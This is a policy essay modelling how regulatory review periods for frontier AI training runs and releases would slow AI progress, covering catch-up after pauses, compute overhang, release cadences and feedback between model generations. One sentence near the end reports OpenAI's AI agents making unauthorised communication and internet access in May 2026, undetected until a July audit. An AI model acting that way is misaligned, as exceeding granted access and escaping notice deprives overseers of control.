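If investors will fund only a tenfold increase before they see returns, a developer cannot make up for a long delay by asking for 20 times as much. But this limit would apply to spending, and compute can grow faster than spending when chips improve.

The limit is also likely to move during a three-month review, because the company's existing models continue to earn revenue and investors get three more months of evidence about demand. Investors might then agree to a larger increase than they would have at the original date. Anthropic's spending does not suggest that investors hold labs to a slow sequence of steps. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023.

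Caution could limit scaling more as the sums get larger. A lab has many ways to fund an increase from $1 billion to $10 billion, but few investors could fund one from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and a mistake at that scale would cost far more.

### Whether engineers need smaller steps

A developer may also need to scale in increments to learn how an algorithm responds to more compute. Epoch AI mentions that a lab wants to know this before it launches a much larger run or builds the infrastructure for one.

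Scaling laws help developers predict how a larger model will perform. Researchers train a series of smaller models, measure how their prediction errors fall as compute and data increase, and extend the pattern to the larger model. The further they extend it, the more likely they are to miss a problem that appears only at the larger size. But the steps of 13x to 15x suggest that a developer can go well beyond fivefold, and it can use the review period to run more experiments on small models.

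Whether approval delays lower the growth rate depends on which experiments need approval. Suppose the rule covers every run that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. A developer could test a new method without approval only below that level. If its next frontier run were 7.5 times as large as the last, it would have to extrapolate at least 75-fold from those tests. It could apply to run a larger test, but would have to wait for that approval too.

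The approval process itself could make developers more cautious. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which an applicant predicts what its model will be able to do, and the prediction determines the safety and security measures during training. An applicant that overestimates the model's abilities pays for unnecessary measures, but if it underestimates them, the regulator may pause training or examine the company more closely. Larger jumps are harder to predict, so a developer might choose a smaller step to avoid these consequences. If it reduced its step from 5x to 4x and the cycle still took 15 months, growth would fall from 3.6x to 3x a year.

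### Rules that cap the jump

A legal cap on the size of each step would be a firmer limit than investors' caution or engineers' need for evidence. Suppose no run could use more than five times the compute of the largest approved run. Even a developer with plenty of money and chips would then need five runs, and five approvals, to get from 1 unit of compute to 3,125. Without the cap, it could try to get there in three runs, each about 15 times as large as the last, and would wait for only three reviews.

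By contrast, if a cap limited growth per year, the review would not slow the frontier any further than the cap already did. The bounds on growth in the SAFE AI Act draft, which Hashim and colleagues describe, could take this form. If the limit were 3x a year, a developer with a 12-month cycle could take steps of 3x, and one with a 15-month cycle could take steps of about 3.9x and still grow 3x a year.

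## The view that developers win back part of the lost time

A developer's resources may keep growing while it waits for approval. It then resumes work with more chips and better methods than it would have had at the same stage without the delay, so it can move faster and shorten the lag. If it catches up fast enough, the total lag stays limited even with a wait before every run, because the developer eventually recovers as much time between waits as it loses in each one.

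### How complete catch-up could be

AI Impacts has two simple models of a paused lab. The lab catches up fully in one and stays behind by a constant lag in the other. Full catch-up is more plausible if progress depends mainly on things that improve without the lab, such as chip prices, and a constant lag is more plausible if it depends mainly on the lab's own work.

One way to choose between them is to ask how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most and a paused lab can catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, the lab also needs what researchers learned in the intervening years. AI Impacts raises this question but does not know the answer.

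AI Impacts does give reasons to doubt that developers would fully catch up. A lab learns from each run, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also help labs build later ones by speeding up research, bringing in revenue, attracting investors and skilled staff, and showing how people use chatbots. A paused lab misses some of this, though less if the rule delays only release, because it still learns from training the model. Progress can also slow later progress, for example if frightening new abilities lead governments to intervene, but AI Impacts thinks the effects that speed it up are larger.

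### One long pause

Gan's model can be used to calculate a partial catch-up. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from the bottom to the top of the capability scale. Its compute doubles every six months, which is enough to double the speed of its research each year even if it keeps using the same AI model.

Each level of capability requires a fixed amount of research, whether or not the lab has paused. One unit is the amount of research the lab could do in a year at its initial speed. Because its speed keeps rising, the lab does 1.44 units in the first 12 months and 2.64 units over the full 18 months.

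A lab that pauses for the first 12 months is therefore 1.44 units short at month 18. But by then it can do 2.83 units of research a year and is still speeding up, so it needs only 5.2 more months to finish. This is less than the 12 months it paused because it lost its least productive year and makes up the work when it has far more compute.

With time in months, Gan's formula for a pause becomes

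2^(t_p/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1)

Here t₀ is the month the lab would reach a given level without the pause, and t_p is the month it reaches that level with the pause. The pause starts in month z and lasts δ months. For a 12-month pause at the start, the last term equals 1.

| Month reached without the pause | Month reached with the pause | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Just after month 0 | 12 | 12 months |
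| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 months |

The lab still reaches the first levels after the pause a full year late, and a rival could overtake it before it catches up. A later pause leaves less time to recover. If the same 12-month pause began in month 10, the lab would finish 8.5 months late.

How much developers catch up depends on how fast compute grows. Gan assumes growth of 4x a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity was growing 2.6x a year. At that rate, still assuming 18 months at full speed, the final lag would be 6.6 months. If compute didn't grow at all, the lag would be the full 12 months.

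### A wait before every run

Gan calculates the effect of a single pause, but the same equation can describe a lab that stops all capability research for three months before each 12 months of work. This extension assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for years beyond Gan's 18-month scenario.

| Cycle | Lag at the end of the wait | Lag after the next 12 months of work |
|---|---|---|
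| 1 | 3.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 3 | 5.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 5.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Long run | 5.6 months | 2.6 months |

Each wait adds three months to the lag, and the lab then wins back a little over half of the total. The lag grows until the lab wins back three months after each wait, and from then on it varies between 2.6 and 5.6 months. Without catch-up, five such waits would leave the lab 15 months behind.

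There is a quicker way to estimate the long-run average. A lab that stops for three months in every 15 loses a fifth of its research time, so it progresses roughly like a lab that never stops but has only 80% of the usual research capacity. Gan's formula for a lab with a permanently smaller share of compute for research implies that the lag approaches

lag = ln M / γ

M is the normal research capacity divided by the reduced capacity, here 1/0.8 = 1.25. The growth rate of research capacity, γ, is 0.693 a year, so capacity doubles every year. The lag is then ln(1.25)/0.693 = 0.32 years, or about four months. That is how long the lab's research capacity takes to grow by 25% and make up for the fifth it lost.

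More frequent waits have a larger effect, but the lag still levels off. The lag averages about seven months when the lab works for six months between three-month waits, and about 12 months when it works for three. If the lab can keep doing research at half capacity during the waits, the average lag in the original example falls to less than two months.

Some rules limit research continuously instead of imposing waits. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts the share of compute a lab can use for capability research from 50% to 7.7%. The lab finishes 12 months late, but about 11 months of that delay have accumulated by the time it is halfway up the capability scale. The AI Futures Project criticises constant limits on research compute because they cause most of their delay at low capability levels. The project thinks extra time is more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous but also more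 useful for safety research.

The lag stays bounded only if compute grows independently of the waits. If the lab's compute stopped growing whenever its research stopped, each wait would permanently add three months to the lag. Even if the rule only reduced investment enough to slow compute growth from 4x to 3.6x a year, the lag would grow by about 0.9 months every year, without limit.

A short wait probably has little effect on the chips a lab receives in the next year or two. Given the long lead times Epoch AI describes, the lab has already ordered many of those chips or begun building the data centres that will hold them. But if repeated waits reduce revenue, the lab may order fewer chips for later, and the lag could start to grow well after the rule appeared to have only a limited effect.

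### Better technology at a later start

A training run that starts later can use newer chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this fact to calculate how long a run should last if a developer wants to get the most compute for its money by a set date. An early start gives more time to train, but a late start gives better technology. If the chips that a fixed budget can buy improve at a rate g, then

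total compute = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

Here S is the date the run starts, T is the date it ends (not the gap between generations), and H₀ is the computing power the budget could buy at time 0. The total is largest when the run lasts 1/g.

If only chips improve, this gives a best run length of about 3.6 years. Developers have more reason to wait if algorithms also improve and budgets grow, and including both shortens the best length to 6.5 months. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms improve 3x a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year. These two rates give a best length of 8.6 months.

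For a run of about this length, a short delay only slightly reduces effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a developer plans to train for 8.6 months, but approval comes three months late. If the run still ends on the original date, it has 65% of the planned training time. But three months of progress in chips and algorithms makes each month of training about 1.4 times as productive, so the run gets 92% of its planned effective compute. A one-month delay would reduce effective compute by less than 1%, and a six-month delay would reduce it by 39%.

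A developer that has already installed its chips cannot benefit from newer ones. With better algorithms alone, the run in the example would get 86% of its planned effective compute. If the regulator also required the developer to use the algorithms in its original application, the run would get 65%.

The same delay takes away a larger share of a shorter run's effective compute. With new chips and algorithms, a six-month run that started three months late would get 71% of its planned effective compute. The developer could make up the difference by using more chips at once. Sevilla and colleagues note that companies renting chips have an incentive to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of them. This works best for runs that need only a small part of the available rental capacity, so it may not help the largest runs.

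### Fewer and larger runs

A fixed approval delay lasts as long for a small covered run as for a large one. Developers can therefore reduce their total waiting time by combining several runs into one, much as a factory with a long set-up time makes larger batches.

The table assumes a three-month wait during which the developer cannot work on the next model.

| Work between waits | Time between models | Waiting time in five years |
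|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 27 months | 7 months |

In the extension of Gan's model, a developer that worked for 24 months between waits instead of 12 would reduce its average lag from about four months to two. But it would then have to use each model for up to 27 months before replacing it with a better one, and it would lose the experience of the intermediate runs, which AI Impacts considers important. The best schedule therefore depends on how much a developer learns from each run.

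### Work that needs no approval

While a large run waits for approval, the developer can use the chips for experiments below the approval threshold. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and that run took nine months on the same chips. During a three-month wait, the developer could do almost a third as much computation as that run used, enough for three experiments just below the threshold.

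AI Impacts doubts that labs can make up much time by switching to research on algorithms. People who work on scaling up training may be less good at finding new methods, and a lab that could have made much faster progress on algorithms would probably have done so already. Some improvements also require a large model or are worthwhile only at a larger scale.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the possibility that better algorithms require experiments with a lot of compute. If so, chips that a review leaves free could speed up the search for better algorithms, provided the important experiments fit below the threshold.

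Even a ban on all frontier training would not stop all the work that helps developers advance. The AI Futures Project warns that a company required to use all its compute to serve customers could still collect data for later training, and that its engineers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Both would help the company progress faster once the ban ended.

### Whether catch-up means sudden jumps

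Catch-up shortens the lag by speeding up progress after a delay. Many people therefore worry about overhang, the extent to which labs could quickly build more capable systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. When Gan's lab resumes after its 12-month pause, it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause, and it is still 35% faster at the end.

An international pause could leave governments less time to react if one of them broke the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop advancing AI while their compute keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level in secret. After 24 months, it would need only 5.7.

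Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a much longer pause. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while compute kept growing, by about 100x by 2033 and another 100x by 2040. Forethought uses the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make a rapid, AI-driven advance in software about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, that advance would be 25 times as fast as without the pause, and a year of progress could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the advance would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress could take a day. Some experiments take time however many chips a lab has, so the real increase could be much smaller.

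These figures apply to pauses lasting years. During a three-month wait, compute that doubles every six months grows by only 41%. Progress afterwards would be about 27% faster by Forethought's figures and about 19% faster by Gan's model.

Faster progress does not always increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario would still reduce the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab would later spend less time with each dangerous model. A pause starting after month 12.8 would increase it, because the lab would spend the pause with a more dangerous model. Both results assume that a given gain in capability is equally risky whether it happens quickly or slowly. If rapid gains are riskier, even an early pause could do harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also warns that badly designed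 pauses could do more harm than good. According to Gan, Bostrom's possible reasons include compute overhang.

There is little historical evidence that technologies usually jump forward after a pause. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a researcher examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good examples of this. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped advancing in 1939 because of the Second World War, while aircraft makers developed jet engines. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend before stalling again.

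AI Impacts suggests several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers may leave a field while a ban is in force. A pause in AI could also slow progress in chips, because AI companies buy so many of them. A reader objects in a comment on the AI Impacts website that AI may be different, because many technologies improve mainly through research on the technology, while AI may depend mostly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

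The historical search is less informative about short, regular reviews than about long bans. Investors and engineers have little reason to leave AI over a wait they know will end in three months, so catch-up may be more likely than after a ban. But each wait gives the overhang less time to build up. In the repeated-wait example, the lag never exceeds 5.6 months, and the lab recovers from it gradually.

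Combining runs could cause larger jumps in compute between models than the waits alone would. A developer that trained a new frontier model every 27 months while keeping up growth of 5x a year would use 37 times as much compute in each run as in the one before. A regulator could discourage this by letting the developer keep training during reviews of intermediate versions, or by capping the increase in compute from one approved run to the next.

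## How review periods compare with the time between model generations

AI developers train a new model from scratch roughly once a year, and in between they release improved versions every month or two. A six-month review is half as long as the year between new models, but three times as long as a two-month gap between improved versions. How much a review slows developers therefore depends on which of these releases need approval.

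### New base models and updates

Pretraining is the long training run on text and other data that produces a base model. Further training teaches the base model to follow instructions, use tools and solve hard problems. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can train the same base model further several times and release each result, called an update here, under a new name.

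Model names don't reliably show which models have a new base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, which implies that GPT-5 did not have a fully retrained base, despite its name. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called GPT-5.5 "a new base", as quoted in *GPT 6*, a LifeArchitect.ai page of news about OpenAI's models.

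The table lists the main releases of three developers. For OpenAI and Google, each row starts with a model with a new base. Anthropic's rows follow its version numbers because its new bases are harder to identify.

| Developer | Start of the generation | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 14, 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (September 2024) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February 27, 2025) | GPT-4.1 (April 14), GPT-5 (August 7), GPT-5.1 (November 12), GPT-5.2 (December 11), GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5, 2026), GPT-5.4 (March 5) |
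| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April 23, 2026) | GPT-5.6 (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (September 3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 22) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 6, 2023) | 1.5 Pro (February 15, 2024), 2.0 Pro (February 5, 2025), 2.5 Pro (March 25) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 3.1 Pro (February 19, 2026), 3.5 Flash (May 19), 3.6 Flash (July 21), 3.7 Flash (August 13), 3.8 Flash (September 2) |
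| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (October 13, 2026) | 4 Carbon (November 10), 4 Hydrogen (November 12), 4 Neon (November 18) |
| Anthropic | Claude (March 14, 2023) | None |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 11, 2023) | Claude 2.1 (November 21) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 (March 4, 2024) | 3.5 Sonnet (June 20), upgraded 3.5 Sonnet (October 22), 3.7 Sonnet (February 24, 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 (May 22, 2025) | Opus 4.1 (August 5), Sonnet 4.5 (September 29), Opus 4.5 (November 24), Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026), Mythos Preview (April 7, selected partners only), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28) |
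| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9, 2026) | Opus 5 (July 24), Fable 5.1 (September 1), Opus 5.5 (September 22), Fable 5.2 (November 9) |

Some of the later releases may also have had new base models. Gemini 1.5 had a new architecture, so Google probably trained it from scratch, and OpenAI may have done the same with GPT-4o.

OpenAI took almost two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 14 months from there to GPT-5.5. Google took 11 months from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's last two numbered generations arrived after gaps of 15 and 13 months. About a year is therefore a reasonable value of T for new base models, though OpenAI's gap may now be much shorter. It released GPT-6 Astra just over four months after GPT-5.5. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI partly credits work on pretraining for the model, which suggests a new base but does not confirm it.

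Updates have become more frequent. From March 2023 to February 2025, Anthropic released a new main model about every four months, with little variation. Since May 2025, it has released a new version of Opus about every ten weeks. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra came eight weeks apart on average, and Google released three versions of its Flash model within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

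Some published averages make the gaps look even shorter because they combine releases from different companies. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), gives an average of 73 days between major releases from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, and 18 days in 2026. By its count, in the first 265 days of 2026 Anthropic released eight flagship models, or one every 33 days, and OpenAI released six, or one every 44 days. The combined rate affects a regulator's workload, but T is the gap between one developer's own models.

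### How long a training run lasts

In early 2025, it took about three months to train a leading model, while new frontier models came one to two years apart, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The training run filled only an eighth to a quarter of the time between models. Developers can keep improving their methods during a run, so some of the other work in the cycle can overlap with training.

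Training runs have probably become longer since. Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models that the length of runs grows 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). At that rate, three months in March 2025 would have become about five and a half months by December 2026. Epoch AI's own trend reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about seven and a half months now. These are extrapolations, and a particular run could be much shorter or longer.

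Training runs will probably not grow much beyond 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's best estimate of the longest run that makes economic sense given how fast chips and algorithms improve. The estimate's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, so even at the top of that range, runs much longer than a year would be a poor use of money.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory behind this estimate with past training runs. The runs' lengths were within all of Epoch AI's upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support the theory's account of how researchers decide when to stop. Developers may have kept runs short for other reasons. If so, better algorithms or chips would not affect run lengths in the way the theory predicts.

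Training runs of five to eight months leave four to seven months of a yearly cycle. Suppose a rule barred a developer from starting a new base model until the previous one had finished training and received approval. If the developer did all its other work during the run and the review, a 30-day or 45-day review would not lengthen the yearly cycle. A six-month review would lengthen it unless the run took six months or less.

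Such a rule would have more effect on a developer that already overlaps its runs. *GPT 6* includes a report that GPT-6 Astra was in testing by early August 2026, about three and a half months after GPT-5.5 came out. If Astra had a new base model that took five months or more to pretrain, OpenAI must have begun that run before releasing GPT-5.5.

### How long models wait before release

A review before release delays a model only if it lasts longer than the developer would have held the model back anyway. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published safety report on the model, staff received an early version on February 24, 2026, and selected partners received the model six weeks later, on April 7. Before wide internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems.

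If a regulator had begun a 30-day review on February 24, it would have finished before the partners got access. A 45-day review would have delayed their access by three days, and a six-month review by about four and a half months. If the review had instead come before internal use, even a 30-day review would have kept the model from Anthropic's staff for about four extra weeks, because the company's own check took only a day.

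Mythos was an unusual case, since Anthropic was worried about its skill at cyberattacks and did not offer it to the public. But AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes it as normal for developers to keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internal for months while they test and refine them. In January 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. That implies a wait of two to five months between training and release if he meant the original version, released in June 2024, or six to nine months if he meant the upgraded version released that October.

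Outside users also get early access to some models. One tester quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* had used GPT-5.6 "for months" before its broad release on July 9, 2026. The government requested part of that wait, so it does not show how long OpenAI would have taken on its own. Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before its general release, and did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon.

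These examples may not be typical. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collects public information on how long outside evaluators get to test models before release, and warns that developers often do not disclose how long this testing lasts. The available figures suggest that many developers could fit in a 30-day or 45-day review with little extra delay if the regulator started as soon as training ended, but that few could fit in a six-month review.

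A quick update leaves much less time for a review. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7 Flash. A 30-day review would have delayed the newer model by at least ten days, unless Google had finished it before releasing 3.7 Flash.

### Reviews of 30 days, 45 days and six months

The 30-day and 45-day periods come from the June 2026 executive order and the blocked Senate bill. The table applies both to the gaps between actual models, along with a much longer period of six months for comparison. It shows the strictest case, in which a developer cannot work on its next model until the last one is approved, so the growth rate falls to T/(T + D) of its normal value.

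| Gap between models | Example | Growth left with 30 days | With 45 days | With six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 70% |
| 11 months | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 92% | 88% | 65% |
| 4 months | Claude releases, 2023 to early 2025 | 80% | 73% | 40% |
| 2 months | OpenAI releases, 2025 to 2026 | 67% | 57% | 25% |
| 3 weeks | Gemini Flash, summer 2026 | 41% | 32% | 10% |

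A 30-day review of base models released 14 months apart would reduce growth from 5x a year to about 4.5x. The same review of models released two months apart would reduce it to 2.9x. A six-month review would reduce growth to 3.1x for the base models and 1.5x for the models released two months apart.

The lower rows probably exaggerate the slowdown, because developers choose how often to release updates. A developer that makes an update every two months could combine six of them and apply for approval once a year. With a six-month review, it would keep 67% of its growth rate instead of 25%, even in the strictest case. Engineers also rarely have to stop working on one update while another is under review.

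An update to an existing model usually raises maximum training compute by less than a new base model does. But OpenAI released GPT-5 and four successors without a fully retrained base model. A rule that delayed such models would keep real improvements from users even if it barely changed the trend in compute.

If six-month reviews can overlap, the public gets updates at the old rate, but each is six months old when it arrives. That is a long time by present standards. In data from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications, a model's half-life in use was six weeks, and most AI traffic went to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*). However, customers switch partly because something newer is available, so they would probably keep each model longer if updates came out less often.

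Overlapping reviews also make more work for the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a flagship model about every 19 days in the first nine months of 2026. By Little's law, the regulator would have between one and two of their models under review at a time with a 30-day review period, and about ten with a six-month period. 新智元 counts at least 28 flagship models from ten Chinese developers over the same months. If those also needed approval, the six-month period would put about 29 models under review at a time.

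### What counts as a new run

A rule that requires approval for "a training run" has to specify when one run ends and another begins. Otherwise a developer may not know whether it has to wait once a year or every few weeks. For example, OpenAI released one new base model and six updates in the 14 months after GPT-4.5, ending with GPT-5.5. The number of reviews could depend on whether each update counts as a new run. The table gives the total waiting time if none of the reviews overlapped.

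| What needs approval | Number of approvals | With 30 days each | With 45 days each | With six months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base models only | 1 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| New base models and updates | 7 | 7 months | 10 months | 42 months |

A 30-day review of every release would therefore involve more waiting than a six-month review of base models alone.

Kwon and Casper (2026) found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act differ widely in whether they cover models used inside a company. Some exempt research without clearly separating it from everyday internal use. Even where a law explicitly covers internal use, it can be unclear which changes to a model create new duties.

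Reinforcement learning on an approved base model is probably the most important case. A rule that exempts it from new approval would let a developer keep making the model more capable without another review, while a rule that always requires approval could delay even a minor correction to the model's tone by months.

A compromise would require approval once further training exceeded 10% of the compute used for the original model. Successive updates would have to count together. If each used 4%, none would reach the limit alone, but the third would bring the total to 12%. Compute would still be an imperfect trigger, because a small amount of well-chosen training can add a dangerous skill.

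Developers also save checkpoints during a run, partly so they can resume after a hardware failure. Requiring approval for every restart would make little sense, but if resuming never counted as a new run, a developer could train an old checkpoint for many more months under the original approval. Epoch AI notes that, with engineering effort, developers can add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run. A run could therefore use more compute than the developer applied for, even if it ended on time, unless the approval limited total compute.

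In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, on a large model's answers. This is a separate training run, but the resulting model is normally less capable than the original. Requiring approval for it would delay products and take up the regulator's time without doing much to slow progress in the most capable models. Exempting distilled models would be riskier if the original had never been reviewed, because the distilled model could give the public its first access to some of the original's abilities.

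Rules at the release stage need similar definitions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna), which could count as one application or three. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. A regulator might review that model once or test each set of safeguards separately.

Even a clear definition of the final run would leave out most of the computing that goes into a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) supports this with new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Developers also use compute for experiments at various scales, for generating training data and for models they never release. A rule covering only the final run would let this work continue during a review. If the rule also covered large experiments, a developer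 could have to wait several times before applying for approval of the model it meant to release.

### Time to build and time to check

No one publishes regular figures on how long each frontier model takes to build and to review. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers publish both figures for every generation. Time to build would run from the start of training until the model was ready for release. Time to check would be how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents it had set in advance. The team would report what the model could now do, what people could no longer trust it with, and what remained unexplained.

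The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues does not require a review to take less time than training, and they warn that a review's length does not determine its quality. They are more concerned with what they call review debt, which a developer builds up by training or deploying a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one.

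To limit this debt, each developer would publish a rule in advance for what it must finish before its next major step. The rule might require certain tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to either resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. A developer could publish the rule and both times without waiting for its rivals or a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave binding consequences to a later contract, because limiting only one company would put it at a disadvantage.

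Under a completion rule, the delay D is not fixed. The developer waits as long as the check takes, which might be two months for one model and eight for a later one. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and one team needs three months to check each. In a year, the developer releases six models and the team checks four, so two remain unchecked. If each release had to wait for the check of the previous model, releases would come three months apart. If checks took longer as models became more capable, the time between releases would keep growing, which a fixed review period would not cause.

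Published build times would also show how much of a cycle a review takes up, although build time is not the same as T. A developer with two overlapping eight-month runs could release a new base model every four months. It is also unclear whether the clock for an update should start with the original pretraining or the latest round of further training. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect developers to try to manipulate the figures. They want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs and record build time in stages from the first training run, so that a developer cannot start the clock late.

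A developer that releases a model about every two months could have its next one ready before it understands a serious problem with the current one. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised communication and internet access by the company's AI agents, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's recent releases have also been about two months apart on average.

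## Whether delayed models are needed to build their successors

Delaying a model delays its successor only if the developer needs the first model to build the second. Developers use finished models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. They also sell access to these models, and the revenue helps pay for the chips that train the next one. Both uses create feedback loops, because a better model brings more research or more money, which leads to a still better model.

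### Which gate delays which loop

| Gate | Use in research | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delayed | Delayed |
| Before internal use | Delayed | Delayed if release has to wait too |
| Before release | Not delayed | Delayed |

A release gate deprives researchers only of what they would have learned from outside users. This loss can matter somewhat because, as the AI Futures Project notes, companies could train later models on records of how customers use current ones.

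A gate before internal use slows research without stopping it, because staff still have older models. A company may also shift chips to other models, as OpenAI did in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. The figures cover only one week and don't measure how much researchers learned from using the chips.

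### How lateness passes from one model to the next

The feedback strength, φ, measures how strongly better models speed up the research that produces later ones. At φ = 0, they don't help at all. At φ = 0.5, a model that arrives two months late makes its successor one month late, in addition to the successor's own review. In general,

lateness of a model = D + φ × lateness of the previous model

The table applies this rule to a three-month review before internal use.

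| Model | Months late at φ = 0 | At φ = 0.5 | At φ = 0.8 | At φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 15 |
| Long run | 3 | 6 | 15 | No limit |

Each model passes on a fraction φ of its lateness to its successor, so the total lag is D(1 + φ + φ² + ...). For φ below 1, the lag approaches D/(1 − φ), which is D at φ = 0, 2D at φ = 0.5 and 5D at φ = 0.8. At φ = 1, the lag grows by a full review period every generation, as in the strict chain.

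A simple growth model leads to the same formula. Suppose research never stops, but researchers can use only approved models. If A is the level of the frontier and C stands for the chips and people available for research, then

speed of progress = C(t) × A(t − D)^φ

The term A(t − D) is the newest approved model, which the developer finished D months ago. Suppose C grows at a steady rate c and the frontier at a rate g. The left side of the equation then grows at g and the right side at c + φg. The two must be equal for growth to be steady, so

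g = c/(1 − φ)

The review period does not appear in this result, so a review does not change the long-run growth rate. It does lower the level of the frontier. Researchers work with a model that is D months old, which multiplies their pace by e^(−φgD). This makes the next models weaker, which slows research further, until newly trained models arrive φD/(1 − φ) months late. Each model also waits D months for review, so the total lag is D/(1 − φ) months.

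Growth returns to its old rate because C keeps growing whatever the regulator does. φ is also the share of growth that comes from feedback, since without feedback the frontier would grow at c = (1 − φ)g.

If the frontier grows 5x a year, a three-month review eventually leaves the best approved model at 67% of the level it would have reached without the review if φ = 0, 45% if φ = 0.5, and 13% if φ = 0.8. When feedback is strong, the lag can take years to settle. At φ = 0.8, it is only about 10 months after five generations and eventually reaches 15. Growth stays below its old rate until the lag settles, so a temporary slowdown could look permanent in early data.

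The revenue loop can also be part of φ, if companies buy more chips when their models earn more. Suppose, for illustration, that research use contributes 0.3 to φ and revenue contributes 0.1. A three-month gate before internal use that also holds back release would delay both loops, and the public would get each model 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5 months late. A three-month gate on release alone would delay only the revenue. The company's own researchers would get the next model 0.3 months late, and feedback would gradually raise that delay to only half a month. The public would then get models 3.5 months late.

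### Feedback strong enough to sustain growth

At φ = 1, feedback alone can keep the frontier growing exponentially, even if the developer never adds another chip or researcher. A review then lowers the growth rate permanently. If the frontier would grow at rate r without a review and C stays constant, the new rate is the λ that solves

λ = r × e^(−λD)

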